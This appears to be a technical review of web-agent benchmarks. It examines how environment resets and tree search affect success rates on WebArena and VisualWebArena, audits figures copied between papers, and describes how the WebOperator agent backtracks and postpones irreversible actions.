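Compared with the benchmarks' usual Docker containers, CUA-Sandbox completed up to 6.2 times as many attempts in the same time and used 9.2 times less memory per environment and 504 times less additional storage. Yan and colleagues also ran four models on three benchmarks in both systems, with the same prompts, settings and graders. All 12 success rates were higher in CUA-Sandbox. Most differences were between 0.4 and 3.5 percentage points, but one model rose from 24.4% to 34.4% on OSWorld. Yan and colleagues present these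 results as evidence that sharing the application preserves performance. The results also suggest that the two systems were not quite equivalent for the agents, since random variation would be unlikely to favour the same system all 12 times.

### Effects outside the workspace

Both systems can restore only what is inside them. Huang and colleagues note that restoring a local workspace "cannot undo effects outside its boundary".

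Suppose the agent's browser runs in a container and the lamp shop is a real website. Write the state as (x, y, z), where x is the container, y the shop's database and z everything that the shop has already set in motion, such as the card payment, the confirmation email and the parcel. If the agent saves a snapshot at step k, orders lamp A and restores the snapshot, the result is

(xₖ, y, z)

Restoring the container returns the browser to the list of lamps, but the order still exists. This can be worse than not going back, because the restored container has no record of the order. Unless the agent keeps its notes elsewhere, it may order the lamp a second time.

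Network connections raise a similar problem. If BunshinRL copied a browser along with its open connection to a shop, two browsers would share a connection that the shop treats as belonging to one, and a request might be sent twice. The system therefore closes outside connections when it makes a copy, and each copy opens its own.

It can also block outside traffic from a copy until the agent has committed to that branch. This is safe, but the agent can't get information that only the outside service has. An agent in a blocked copy could fill in the lamp shop's order form but couldn't reach the confirmation page to see the delivery date, which was its reason for trying the branch. Blocking works better when the agent can judge the result before the result leaves the workspace. For example, an agent can write five versions of an email in five copies, compare them and send one.

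### Copies of real websites

Developers can build a copy of an outside service so that an agent can see what follows an order without placing a real one. Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) wrote 18 applications for the benchmark in *OS-Omni*, including a shop, a bank and a travel-booking service, partly because the real ones depend on user accounts, payments and unstable outside services. These applications support 180 of the benchmark's 300 tasks.

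Building copies of sites by hand is slow, and *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) automates it. Given a real site's address, one AI agent explores the site in a browser and records the layout, the images and other files, and how the page looks before and after each action. From these records it writes a local version with its own data, a fixed starting state and a reset. A second agent, which cannot edit the code, tests the local version against the records. The first agent then uses the records to make repairs, returning to the real site if they don't show what the site should do.

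The separate tester was useful because it found well-supported discrepancies in 39 of 229 pairs of reports, although the builder's own checks had passed in 219 of the 229.

By October 2026 the system had produced copies of 244 sites, with 12,984 tasks that agents had carried out and graders had accepted. For the 84 sites with cost records, model calls cost an average of $2.63 per site, although this figure excludes some calls and the cost of running the system. Training on attempts in these copies raised a small open model's success rate on WebArena-Verified by 13.3 percentage points, which suggests the skills carry over to other sites.

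WebAnything's copies reproduce the look of the original sites better than their behavior. Xie and colleagues compared these copies with WebHarbor, a set that people built with the help of coding agents. In a blind comparison of 14 pages, human judges preferred WebAnything's version 12 times and called the other two ties. In functional tests, however, WebAnything covered 75% of the functions tested, compared with WebHarbor's 80%, and passed every test for 63.3% of them, compared with 76.7%.

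Xie and colleagues never have access to the real site's server, so their system has to infer the server's behaviour from what appears in the browser. This is hardest for irreversible actions, because the exploring agent would have to place a real order to record what follows "Place order". The paper lists five problems that the system fixed for Ctrip, a travel-booking site. They concern rejected logins, destination search, favourites, booking drafts and the reset, and none involves completing a purchase. In a copy of the lamp shop, an agent could place and erase any number of orders, but it could not learn when the real lamp B would arrive.

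## Why can resets make a comparison unfair?

If one agent in a benchmark table reset the site in the middle of its tasks and another worked straight through, the top-ranked agent may not be the best one to use, though readers tend to assume it is. For example, an agent might order the wrong lamp, reset the site to erase the order, and then order the right one. It would score very well, but on a real site the first order would stand and the customer would end up with both lamps.

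### The argument

The charge of unfairness has four premises:

1. Readers use the table to judge which agent would serve a user better on real websites.
2. On most real websites, an agent cannot return the site to an earlier state.
3. Resetting during a task can raise an agent's success rate in ways that are impossible on such websites.
4. The table gives only the success rate, so readers cannot tell how much of it depends on resets.

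It follows that the table can rank an agent that resets above one that would do better for the user.

The claim is only that the ranking can be wrong and so mislead readers, which can happen without anyone cheating. Someone who treats WebArena purely as a test of planning in software that can be rewound would reject the first premise, and the table would not mislead them. Koh and colleagues describe their search as a research product that is not yet meant for deployment. The third premise needs the most explanation because resets help an agent in four ways.

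### Four advantages

The most obvious advantage is that the agent sees real outcomes before it commits to an action, whereas without search it has to guess what a click will do. In an example from Koh and colleagues, the task is to find the post on a classifieds site that contains a particular image. The agent failed when it followed the model's first proposal at every step, but found the post when it used search to try several proposals. Any agent can open a post, look at it and go back, so seeing the outcome first is hardly a privilege here. It becomes a privilege when the action is irreversible, as when the agent orders lamp A to find out when it would arrive.

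Resets also let an agent undo otherwise irreversible mistakes, which is a separate advantage from seeing outcomes. An agent that deletes the wrong forum post may learn nothing from it, but a full reset restores the post and lets the agent try again. If the lamp shop offered a preview of its confirmation page, an agent could see the delivery date without having anything to undo.

A full reset also gives the agent an advantage by keeping discarded branches out of the grade. The agent could order all three lamps during its search and still pass a check that the customer has bought exactly one.

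A reset lets a search escape irreversible mistakes and keeps discarded branches out of the grade only if it restores stored state. The reset in Koh and colleagues' search appears to restore only the browser. The case that their published comparison is unfair is therefore weaker than the general argument suggests, and it depends mainly on the search having seen real outcomes and on how they counted its actions.

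The last of the four advantages is in how actions are counted. Koh and colleagues' agent can score up to 20 states before each action it commits to, or up to 100 states in a run of five actions. The five-action limit excludes all this exploration, whereas the 30-action limit for the agent without search includes every action it took. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that tree search took about three times as many steps as an agent without it.

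*Agent Alpha* (2026), which applies Monte Carlo tree search to agents that operate a computer, has a similar discrepancy. Its agent averaged 7.98 steps per solved task, fewer than its rival, Agent S3, but took 1,116 seconds compared with Agent S3's 313. The step count probably covers only the final path, since the agent took more than three times as long with fewer reported steps. Unlike the other advantages, this one comes from how steps are counted, and researchers could remove it by counting every action an agent executes.

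### How much of the gain comes from undoing mistakes?

Search can gain both by exploring and by undoing irreversible errors. An invented example separates the two gains. Suppose success depends on a single choice. The agent picks the right action with probability p = 0.5. With probability d = 0.3 it enters a harmless dead end, such as the wrong product category. With probability e = 0.2 it makes an irreversible error, such as ordering the wrong lamp. These probabilities are the same on every try.

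If the agent gets only one choice, it succeeds 50% of the time.

If it can leave dead ends and choose again, it carries on until it either succeeds or makes the irreversible error. Its chance of success is

p + dp + d²p + … = p / (1 − d) = p / (p + e) = 0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 71%

If the agent also has full resets and a perfect value function, it can undo the error and recognise the right result, so it succeeds 100% of the time.

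Search thus adds 50 percentage points. Of these, 21 come from leaving dead ends, which an agent can also do on a live site. The other 29 come from undoing the irreversible error, which is impossible on a live site.

On a live site, the same search would order the wrong lamp in 0.2 / 0.7 ≈ 29% of tasks. That is worse than the 20% for the agent with only one choice, because every return from a dead end is another chance to order the wrong lamp.

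The ranking can also reverse. A cautious agent might read the shop's help pages first, never make an irreversible error and complete 80% of the tasks. The search agent would lead it by 100% to 80% in the benchmark table but trail it by 71% to 80% on a live site.

How far the table misleads depends on e. Here p stays at 0.5 and the dead ends make up the rest.

| Chance of an irreversible error (e) | Success on a live site | Success with full resets | Difference in points |
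|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 98% | 100% | 2 |
| 0.05 | 91% | 100% | 9 |
| 0.10 | 83% | 100% | 17 |
| 0.20 | 71% | 100% | 29 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 100% | 50 |

The difference is e / (p + e), so it is zero when the agent cannot do anything irreversible. This is roughly true of tasks that only read a site, which make up much of WebArena. Even when e is above zero, the search agent still beats the cautious agent on a live site as long as e is below 0.125.

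But small risks add up over a long task. If a task has ten such choices in a row, each with e = 0.01, an agent that can leave dead ends but can't undo errors succeeds with probability (0.5 / 0.51)¹⁰ ≈ 82%, while the agent with full resets still succeeds every time.

The difference also disappears if the reset restores only the browser and the grader notices the wrong order. The search then scores 71% on the benchmark, the same as its live score.

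Real searches are far from perfect, as Koh and colleagues' test with the benchmark's own grader showed. These papers also don't report e for their benchmarks. Dihan and colleagues' agent, WebOperator, provides a partial clue about exploration. It completed 54.6% of WebArena's tasks, and about 40% of those successes (about 22% of all tasks) involved at least one return to an earlier state. At most 22 points of its score therefore depended directly on going back. These points should mostly reflect exploration, not the undoing of irreversible errors, because WebOperator stops returning to earlier states once it detects that an action has changed stored state.

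An agent can leave a dead end without tree search, but it has to notice that it is in one. In *Navigating the Infinite Dynamic Web Space*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that reviews its past actions and writes itself hints, such as to return to the home page. It went back in 41% of its WebArena runs and completed 36.5% of the tasks, compared with 25% and 28.6% for AgentOccam-J, an earlier agent running on the same model. The two agents also differ in other ways, so going back may not explain the whole gap. Still, a comparison that attributes all the gains from tree search to resets would overstate the effect of resets.

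### Replies to the charge

An agent that uses WebArena's reset is not cheating, because the benchmark's designers built it. The claim "With resets, this method completes more WebArena tasks" is correct whatever happens on live sites. But the same score does not justify choosing that agent for a real shop. The designers provided the reset so that one run would not affect the next, which gives no reason to expect that an agent that resets during a task will score as well without doing so.

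Koh and colleagues have a better reply, which is that search can in principle be added to any agent. They also describe other teams' techniques, such as written guidelines for each website, as potentially complementary. This answers the complaint that other teams competed on unequal terms, since those teams could add search to their own agents. It does not show that search would still improve results on a site without resets.

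Search does not improve every agent, either. Dihan and colleagues added the parts of WebOperator one at a time and tested each version on 155 WebArena tasks. When they added plain tree search to an agent that already considered several actions at each step, its success rate fell from 54.84% (85 tasks) to 51.61% (80 tasks). This drop may be due to chance, and the complete system later reached 60%. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the gains Koh and colleagues measured on a weak agent would carry over to a strong one.

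Some deployments can also be rewound. Koh and colleagues mention programming and spreadsheets, where a user can undo or reset the agent's changes. If an agent edits files in a container that nobody else uses, resets don't make the comparison unfair, because they are available in deployment too. Li, Inan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica*, describe the opposite case. A company's workspace may hold millions of records with different privacy and access rules, which makes copying it impractical or even forbidden. If an agent instead tries several branches at once on the live system, they interfere with one another. For example, a record deleted in one branch is missing in the others.

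Public websites fall between these cases. *WebRollback* (2025) runs best-first search on live sites by recording each page's address and reopening it to go back. This can restore the page, but it does not undo an action such as placing an order. Because agents can sometimes rewind, the charge of unfairness applies only to deployments where an agent's mistakes affect something its operator cannot restore.

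Defenders can also present results with resets as an upper bound. Li and colleagues compare a method that predicts the results of actions with a version that runs each attempt in the real environment, and they treat the second version's success rate as a ceiling. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) let an agent attempt VisualWebArena tasks repeatedly, with the benchmark's own grader judging each attempt. The success rate rose by up to 21 percentage points after three rounds, which they call an upper bound on what this kind of self-improvement can achieve. The charge of unfairness does not apply to results labelled this way. However, the label has to appear beside the number, because a reader who sees only a success rate will not know that it is a ceiling.

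The term "upper bound" also needs care. Let V_reset be the best success rate that any agent could achieve with resets, and V_forward the best without them. An agent with resets is free never to use them, so

V_reset ≥ V_forward

A published search is only one method, though, and its score can be lower than V_forward. In Dihan and colleagues' test, plain tree search scored lower than the same agent without it. A score with resets can thus serve as a rough ceiling for the same method without resets, but not for other methods. These ceilings are also a poor basis for ranking methods. In the invented example, searches with e = 0.01 and e = 0.20 both score 100% with full resets, but 98% and 71% on a live site.

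One could argue that the real issue is extra computation, which researchers can address by reporting how much each agent uses. Andrade and colleagues do this for VisualWebArena, where they report that Koh and colleagues' search succeeds on 29% of tasks and uses 4.9 times as many tokens as their own base agent, which succeeds on 45% without searching. *Weblica* (2026) also reports that the total number of steps allowed grows in proportion to the number of attempts.

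Such accounting can remove the advantage of uncounted exploration but not the others, because computation and access are independent. An agent can use millions of tokens thinking about a page without acting on the site, and an agent that uses little computation can reset after every click. In the invented example, the search would still score 100% if researchers counted every token and action, since 29 of those points came from erasing orders. Computation is a separate matter, as argued in the reply, so accounting for it does not answer the objection that resets make the comparison unfair.

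### Do researchers exclude reset-based search as unfair?

Several papers omit tree search from some of their results, in most cases because it could not run there. Gu and colleagues tested their own method on VisualWebArena and on two benchmarks of live websites. They left the tree-search entries for the live sites blank because nobody can reset those sites to undo an agent's actions. They did report tree search on VisualWebArena, where it had the highest score, 26.2%, compared with 23.6% for their own method. Since tree search beat their method there, they would have had good reason to object to its use of resets if they had considered it unfair.

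*Web Agents with World Models* (2024) omits tree search from one benchmark because no environment was available for it to search in. On WebArena, it compares its own agent with tree search directly.

Mo and colleagues go further and call backtracking to earlier states infeasible because websites involve irreversible operations. Their WebArena table still lists tree search, at 19.2%, alongside agents that did not reset. *WALT* (2025), which presents an agent that learns reusable tools, also includes tree search among its baselines. It labels the method "test-time scaling", which treats the difference between tree search and the other agents as one of computation.

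Some of these papers discuss fairness in a different sense. In *Agent Alpha*, a fair comparison is one in which both agents use the same language model. Gu and colleagues gave their agent the same kind of marked-up screenshots as the tree-search agent "for fair comparison". Dihan and colleagues use the phrase for a table in which all the tree-search agents run on GPT-4o and have a stated search budget. Elsewhere, they criticise the earlier methods for assuming that every action is reversible, but they treat this as a design weakness and not as a problem with comparing the methods' scores.

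In *Contextual Experience Replay for Self-Improvement of Language Agents*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2025) set one method apart because of the human help it received, but not another that relied on resets. They developed an agent that stores lessons from earlier tasks. In their WebArena table, they mark a competitor, SteP, as "not comparable" and list its score only for reference, because people wrote detailed instructions for it for each website, and extending these to a new website takes human effort. In their VisualWebArena table, they rank tree search (26.4%), which uses resets, alongside their own agent (31.9%) without any such note. A similar objection could apply to resets, which depend on someone having built a copy of the site.

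Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *One Rollout Is All You Get*, come closest to excluding reset-based search because of the access it needs. They study how an agent can improve while it works for a user, and give it one attempt each time a task comes up. The agent may not retry, sample alternatives, branch or reset the environment, because an agent working in a real account could not do so. They compare their method only with the unmodified agent and two memory methods that meet the same conditions, which excludes any search that resets the site. However, they define a different problem, in which the agent also gets no feedback from the grader or the user, and they do not call comparisons in other papers unfair.

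In their experiments, each web task comes up three times, and the harness still resets the sites after every round, while the agent keeps what it has learned. An agent could therefore learn from an irreversible error in one round and avoid it in the next. Unlike in search, every attempt counts towards the success rate, so the attempt with the error would still count as a failure.

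## What do published result tables compare?

Two rows of a results table may differ in language model, harness, step limit or search budget, as well as in access to resets. Many of the figures also come from other papers. Three published tables contain enough detail to show how much some of these differences matter.

### Tree search and memory on VisualWebArena

In Liu and colleagues' method, Contextual Experience Replay, the language model writes notes after each task on the pages it saw, with their addresses and likely uses, and step-by-step instructions for common jobs such as finding a forum. Before the next task, it picks up to five notes of each kind and adds them to its prompt. Despite the method's name, it does not replay actions.

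All four agents in their VisualWebArena table use GPT-4o.

| Agent | Harness | Action limit | Access during a task | Success rate | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | VisualWebArena's own | 5 | Forward-only | 18.9% | Copied |
| Original agent with tree search | VisualWebArena's own | 5, plus up to 20 states per search | Browser reset and replay | 26.4% | Copied |
| Simple agent | BrowserGym | 30 | Forward-only | 26.2% | Rerun |
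| Simple agent with memory | BrowserGym | 30 | Forward-only | 31.9% | New |

Without searching, the simple agent in BrowserGym scored within 0.2 points of tree search, or about two tasks out of 910, so changing the harness made about as much difference as adding search. The higher action limit explains little of the gain, because the original agent reached only 19.8% when Koh and colleagues allowed it 30 actions. The other 6.4 points must come from the prompts, the way the harness presents the page, the version of GPT-4o or chance.

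Memory scores well above search in the table, but the two methods started from different agents. Search raised its starting agent's score by 7.5 points, and memory raised its agent's score by 5.7. The larger gain doesn't show that search is the better method, because search started from a weaker agent, which had more mistakes to correct.

The missing result is tree search in BrowserGym.

| Harness | Without search | With search |
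|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena's own | 18.9% | 26.4% |
| BrowserGym | 26.2% | No result |

If search also added 7.5 points with the better harness, it would reach 33.7% and beat the memory method. It might add almost nothing if search and the better harness mostly correct the same mistakes. Neither result would isolate the effect of resets, because search also adds more proposed actions, a value function and many more model calls.

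Memory also gives an agent an advantage, because the agent practises on the sites where it is graded. Up to five WebArena tasks share a template, so notes from one task may give the agent most of the solution to another. To check for this on the forum, Liu and colleagues counted a template as solved if the agent completed at least one of its tasks. Memory raised the share of templates solved from 44.7% to 60.0%, so it did more than help the agent repeat tasks it could already do. A customer's agent could keep such notes about a real shop but could not reset it.

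On WebArena, memory raised the success rate from 24.3% to 33.2%, and to 36.7% when the agent also started with notes from example tasks. People had designed those tasks and recorded the correct solutions. Liu and colleagues distinguished SteP because it uses human-written instructions, but their own best score also relied on human work on the same sites.

### Two overlapping tables on WebArena

The main WebArena tables in the Plan-MCTS paper (Zhang and colleagues) and the WebOperator paper (Dihan and colleagues) share six baselines. One is the tree-search agent from *Branch-and-Browse* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2025), which divides a task into subtasks and searches for a way to complete each one. The table below combines both tables. A dash under "Limit" means that neither paper lists a limit.

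| Agent | Model | Access during a task | Limit | Plan-MCTS table | WebOperator table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena's own agent | GPT-4-Turbo | Forward-only | – | 16.5% | |
| BrowserGym | GPT-4o or GPT-4 | Forward-only | – | 24.3% | 15.0% |
| Go-Browse | Qwen-2.5-7B | Forward-only | – | | 22.6% |
| AutoEval | GPT-4 | Unclear | – | 26.9% | |
| SteP | GPT-4-Turbo | Forward-only | – | 33.3% | |
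| Agent Workflow Memory | GPT-4-Turbo or GPT-4 | Forward-only, with memory | – | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| Contextual Experience Replay | GPT-4o | Forward-only, with memory | 30 actions | 36.7% | |
| AgentOccam | GPT-4-Turbo | Forward-only | – | 45.7% | 45.7% |
| AgentSymbiotic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Forward-only | – | | 52.1% |
| ScribeAgent | GPT-4o and a trained model | Forward-only | – | | 53.0% |
| Koh and colleagues' tree search | GPT-4o | Browser reset and replay | 5 actions, 20 states per search | 19.2% | 19.2% |
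| Branch-and-Browse | GPT-4o | Saved address, then replay | 10 steps | 35.8% | 35.8% |
| WebPilot | GPT-4o | Returns to earlier states | 10 steps per subtask | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| Plan-MCTS | GPT-4o | Returns to earlier states | 10, apparently plans | 39.2% | |
| WebOperator | GPT-4o | Saved address, then replay | 20 steps | | 54.6% |

Dihan and colleagues copied the results for their tree-search baselines from the original papers, and appear to have copied those for the other baselines. The only baselines Zhang and colleagues implemented themselves are the single-action searches in a separate table, so the baseline results here are apparently copied too. Contextual Experience Replay, Plan-MCTS and WebOperator all run in BrowserGym, but each uses its own prompts and page formats. Most of the other agents have their own harnesses.

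Plan-MCTS has the best result only among the GPT-4o agents in Zhang and colleagues' table, although they describe it as the best overall. AgentOccam, which never returns to an earlier state and ran on an older model, scores 6.5 points higher. Its main technique is to remove irrelevant parts of the page before the model reads it, which Zhang and colleagues adopted for their own harness. The table therefore does not support the idea that search agents beat forward-only agents.

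Plan-MCTS also ran on a partly different benchmark. For the map tasks, Zhang and colleagues used the live OpenStreetMap site because WebArena's copy had limited search. Plan-MCTS completed 24.6% of these tasks, against 46.8% for Branch-and-Browse and 52.3% for AgentOccam. The change of site may explain some of that gap, and its effect on Plan-MCTS's overall score is unknown.

The search budgets also limit different things. Koh and colleagues' limit of 20 states applies to each search, whereas WebOperator's limit of 20 steps covers the whole task. In Plan-MCTS, one unit of the budget appears to be a plan, which may take several clicks.

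Dihan and colleagues helpfully list the budgets beside the scores, but they describe the conditions as identical. In their own results, WebOperator's success rate rose sharply with the number of steps allowed, from 24.4% with five steps to 42.7% with ten, 48.4% with 15 and 54.6% with 20.

Much of WebOperator's 35-point lead over Koh and colleagues' search probably comes from the harness. A larger budget doesn't explain the lead, because Koh and colleagues' search could visit more states. On a subset of 155 tasks, Dihan and colleagues' basic agent, which proposes one action at a time and does not search, completed 47.7%, and the full system completed 60.0%. The subset may be easier than the full benchmark, but the full system's 12.3-point gain over the basic agent is much smaller than the 35-point lead.

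### Errors in copied figures

Copying can also introduce errors. AutoEval, an agent that checks and corrects its own work, scores 20.2% in the WebArena table by Liu and colleagues but 26.9% in the tables by Zhang and colleagues and by He and colleagues. This 6.7-point difference is larger than the 4.2 points that tree search added on WebArena.

BrowserGym's simple agent scores 15.0%, 23.5% or 24.3%, depending on the paper. The 24.3% comes from Liu and colleagues' rerun with GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues credit that figure to the BrowserGym paper, although their score for every site matches the rerun. The 15.0% in Dihan and colleagues' table is inconsistent with the scores for individual sites in the same row, which would average more than 17% over all 812 tasks even if the agent had failed every task that spans several sites.

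AgentOccam's overall score is 45.7% in all three tables that include it, but Dihan and colleagues seem to have put some of its scores under the wrong sites. They list 46.2% for the shop, but no whole number of the shop's 187 tasks gives that percentage, since 86 would be 46.0% and 87 would be 46.5%. The other two tables, by Zhang and colleagues and by He and colleagues, list 46.2% for the shop's administration site, where it corresponds to 84 of 182 tasks.

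### The effect of the model and the harness

Zhang and colleagues ran Plan-MCTS with three models. It completed 38.8% of WebArena tasks with Qwen3-VL-32B, 39.2% with GPT-4o and 55.3% with GPT-5-mini. Switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini added 16.1 percentage points, while searching over plans instead of single actions added 9.5 points with GPT-5-mini. In a table that mixes models, the choice of model could therefore reverse the order of two methods.

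Results listed under the same model name can come from different versions of the model. Liu and colleagues used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The paper by He and colleagues names a version dated December 2023, before OpenAI released the model. Dihan and colleagues name a version from January 2025. Steel.dev, a company that maintains a leaderboard of web agents, could not match it to any version OpenAI has documented.

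In *cotomi Act*, Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues (2026) changed one part of the harness and kept the model fixed. They ran Gemma-4-31B-IT three times on 82 tasks from WebArena-Verified. The model completed 40.6% of tasks when it was given the full accessibility tree, and 53.3% when the harness also described in words what had just changed on the page, such as a new "Submit" button. This 12.7-point gain required no search or resets.

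Model and harness often change together. *OpAgent* (2026) reports that its specially trained model alone completed 38.1% of WebArena tasks, counting a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. The full agent, which adds a planner, a component that reviews mistakes and another that summarises, completed 71.6%. According to Steel.dev, all three added components run on Gemini 3 Pro, so the 33.5-point gap includes the effect of adding a second, stronger model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent harnesses, recommends treating such scores as results for the combination of model and harness.

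### Does any experiment test resets alone?

None of these papers holds the model, prompts and budget fixed and varies only whether the agent may reset. Several come close.

He et al. tested Branch-and-Browse with and without search, using the same model and the same overall budget. Without search, it completed 23.9% of WebArena tasks. Searching one action ahead, with five options each time, raised this to 31.5%, and searching five actions ahead raised it to 35.8%. The average time per task rose from 8.2 to 12.4 minutes. This is good evidence that search helped this agent, but the version with search also compares alternatives and scores pages, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of being able to go back. To go back, the agent opens a saved address and repeats the remaining actions, which does not restore the site.

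The closest match is the step in Dihan and colleagues' test that added plain tree search to WebOperator, which lowered its success by five tasks out of 155. The search let the agent return to earlier states but hardly changed the average number of actions it proposed (25.3 before and 24.8 after). Success fell by four tasks on the forum and one in the shop.

The fall of five tasks is weak evidence about going back in general, because results can change by four tasks even on a site where nothing is irreversible. The next version of the agent handled irreversible actions more carefully and returned to earlier pages faster. It regained the four forum tasks, perhaps because its searches left fewer unwanted posts. But it also lost four map tasks, and the map site is read-only, so that loss must come from the new way of returning or from chance.

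Koh and colleagues compared search with re-ranked complete attempts, using similar amounts of computation for each. This tests a different contrast, between returning to a midpoint and starting again. It cannot show how either method would compare with an agent that had the same computation but only one run.

### The best scores in late 2026

The tree-search results of 2024 are now far below the best scores on WebArena.

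| System | Reported | Success rate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| cotomi Act | May 2026 | 75.7% | Compares several proposed actions before executing one |
| Qwen-UI-Agent | July 2026 | 73.6% | A single trained model with 27 billion parameters |
| WebTactix | February 2026 | 73.2% | Tree search in parallel browser tabs |
| OpAgent | January 2026 | 71.6% | Planning, review and error recovery |
| Koh and colleagues | July 2024 | 19.2% | Tree search with browser resets |

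Oyamada and colleagues' agent reached 74.4% without comparing proposed actions, so that step added only 1.3 points. On the 179 tasks that people have also attempted, the full agent completed 80.4% and people completed 78.2%. Unlike OpAgent, it had no site-specific instructions, only clarifications of the answer format.

Search can still produce a top score. *WebTactix* opens candidate actions in parallel tabs, stores each page's content in a tree and can return to a branch it skipped earlier. The tabs can hold different page states, but they all act on the same shop. If the agent put lamp A in the cart in one tab and lamp B in another, the cart would normally hold both. This approach therefore suits comparing pages better than trying out purchases.

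The leading scores are too close to rank, partly because the systems were not scored by the same grader. Steel.dev's leaderboard, which in November 2026 omitted cotomi Act, puts WebTactix first with 74.3%. That figure leaves out 13 tasks without a valid result, and counting them as failures gives the 73.2% above. Oyamada and colleagues had three people check the automatic grader's verdicts because it wrongly passed some attempts and wrongly failed others. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) points out that the score in the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) also depends on corrections to some answers and graders.

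Such corrections can change an agent's score even when its behavior stays the same. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), a human review of 165 tasks, describes how an agent can be marked as failing because it gives a correct answer in the wrong format, or reaches the right state and then carries on. WebArena-Verified repairs many of these problems, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports a score of 67.3% on it. Even on WebArena-Verified, the number of tasks tested can vary. *Web$hell* (2026) tested 789 of the 812 because its researchers could not download the Wikipedia data for the rest.

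Newer benchmarks leave more room for improvement. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) has 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications. Two coding agents, Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, each completed 62.3% of the tasks within 50 steps. The best result in a generic web-agent harness was 30.3%. The models tested in that harness were different, so the gap again combines the effects of model and harness.

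No result from late 2026 clearly leads on VisualWebArena. The search method from He and colleagues reached 32.7% with GPT-4o, ahead of Koh and colleagues' 26.4%. Andrade and colleagues' basic agent scored higher than both in 2025, reaching 45% without search.

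## Can tree search backtrack without a reset?

A search can return to many earlier pages by reopening their URLs, provided the URL still loads the right page and the agent hasn't since changed anything relevant in the site's stored state. WebOperator, a search agent built by Dihan and colleagues, checks both conditions as it searches. *WebRollback* and Branch-and-Browse also reopen URLs, but with fewer checks.

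### How WebOperator goes back

To return to an earlier target page, Koh and colleagues' search replays every action from the task's starting page. WebOperator replays from a checkpoint closer to the target. A page qualifies as a checkpoint if its address differs from the previous page's and its content stays the same when the browser reloads it. If the target is k actions from the start and the nearest checkpoint before it is c actions from the start, going back takes one page load and k − c actions.

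Suppose the agent takes eight actions to reach the lamp shop's "Lighting" page, then opens a filter menu and types a maximum price of $25. It looks at lamp A and rejects it. To return to the filtered list, it opens the "Lighting" page's URL and repeats the two filter actions instead of all ten actions.

The agent does this in a second browser tab and leaves the first tab where it is. As it replays, it compares each page in the new tab with the copy it saved on its first visit. Live pages are rarely identical on two visits, so the agent mainly checks the element that the next action will use, such as the link to lamp B. The element must have the same identifier, label and other properties as before, and the elements around it must match too. A new advertisement elsewhere on the page may make no difference, but the replay would stop if a lamp's button now read "Sold out".

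If everything matches, the agent closes the old tab and continues in the new one. At the first mismatch, it closes the new tab, abandons the intended action and picks another. Dihan and colleagues acknowledge that on a site that changes constantly, every attempt to go back may fail, and the agent then works forward like one without search.

In the paper's description, the agent compares the pages before each repeated action, but in the pseudocode it compares them after each one, so it carries out the first repeated action on a page it has not yet checked.

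### Recognising and postponing risky actions

Reopening an earlier URL does not undo changes to stored state, so WebOperator also has to recognise the actions that make such changes. Dihan and colleagues call these actions destructive. The term covers actions the agent could undo, such as putting a lamp in the cart, as well as irreversible ones.

The agent can postpone a destructive action because, unlike Koh and colleagues' search, it scores actions before carrying them out. In WebOperator, GPT-4o first turns the task into a checklist. For each proposed action, it then judges whether each item is done, in progress or not done. The score is

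r = (1/L) · Σ [P(done) + 0.5 · P(in progress)]

where L is the number of items and each P is the probability that the model gives to that verdict. Say the checklist for the desk lamp has three items, which are to find the lamps, choose one and order it. If the probabilities of "done" are 0.9, 0.2 and 0, and those of "in progress" are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1, the items score 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05, and the action scores 0.5.

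A separate heuristic predicts whether the action is destructive. It flags button clicks and typing that ends with the Enter key, because both often submit forms. The exceptions are buttons that open a menu and buttons with labels such as "Back", "Search" or "Refresh". It also allows clicks on links and any action taken while logged out.

After the action, WebOperator runs a second check on the method of each web request that the browser sent. GET normally retrieves data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE usually send, change or remove it. WebOperator treats any of the last four as a sign that stored state has changed.

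The agent normally leaves destructive actions until no safe action remains. It also postpones ending the task until it has found enough possible endings to choose from. But in the pseudocode, when the queue holds more than four actions, or more than one destructive action, the agent can take the action at the front even if it is destructive. Since the agent proposes up to three actions per step, the queue can exceed four at the second step. Each destructive action also lowers the four-action limit by one, down to a minimum, so the agent is more likely to be allowed to act destructively before trying all the safe actions later in the task.

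After a destructive action, the agent empties the queue and makes the current page the root of a new tree. It no longer returns to states from before the action, because the saved copies may be out of date.

In the lamp shop, the agent would ideally look through the help pages before clicking "Place order" for lamp A. If it found no delivery times there, it would eventually place the order, learn that the lamp arrives on Monday and start a new tree from the confirmation page. Postponing the order lets the agent look for a safer source of information first, but doesn't help when only an order reveals that information.

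### Cases where the rules fail

The table applies the two checks to four cases, assuming that the second check follows every action.

| Action | Check before | Check after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A logged-in customer clicks "Place order" | Destructive | Destructive (POST) | Postponed if possible, then a new tree |
| A logged-in customer clicks "Apply filters", which sends a POST request | Destructive | Destructive (POST) | The agent discards a tree that was still valid |
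| A logged-in customer clicks a "Delete" link, which sends a GET request | Safe | Safe (GET) | The agent deletes the item and may later repeat the action |
| A guest clicks "Place order" | Safe | Destructive (POST) | The agent orders without delay and finds out afterwards |

The second row is a false alarm. Websites also use POST for searches whose terms are too long for an ordinary request, according to documentation from the C++ Alliance. Many sites also report clicks to analytics services by POST. Unless the agent ignores these reports, it could discard its tree after clicking an ordinary link on a live site. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2025) defines a newer request method that can carry a long query and is safe by definition. http.dev's *HTTP Methods* lists QUERY as a published specification, RFC 10008. It could help, but only on sites that adopt it.

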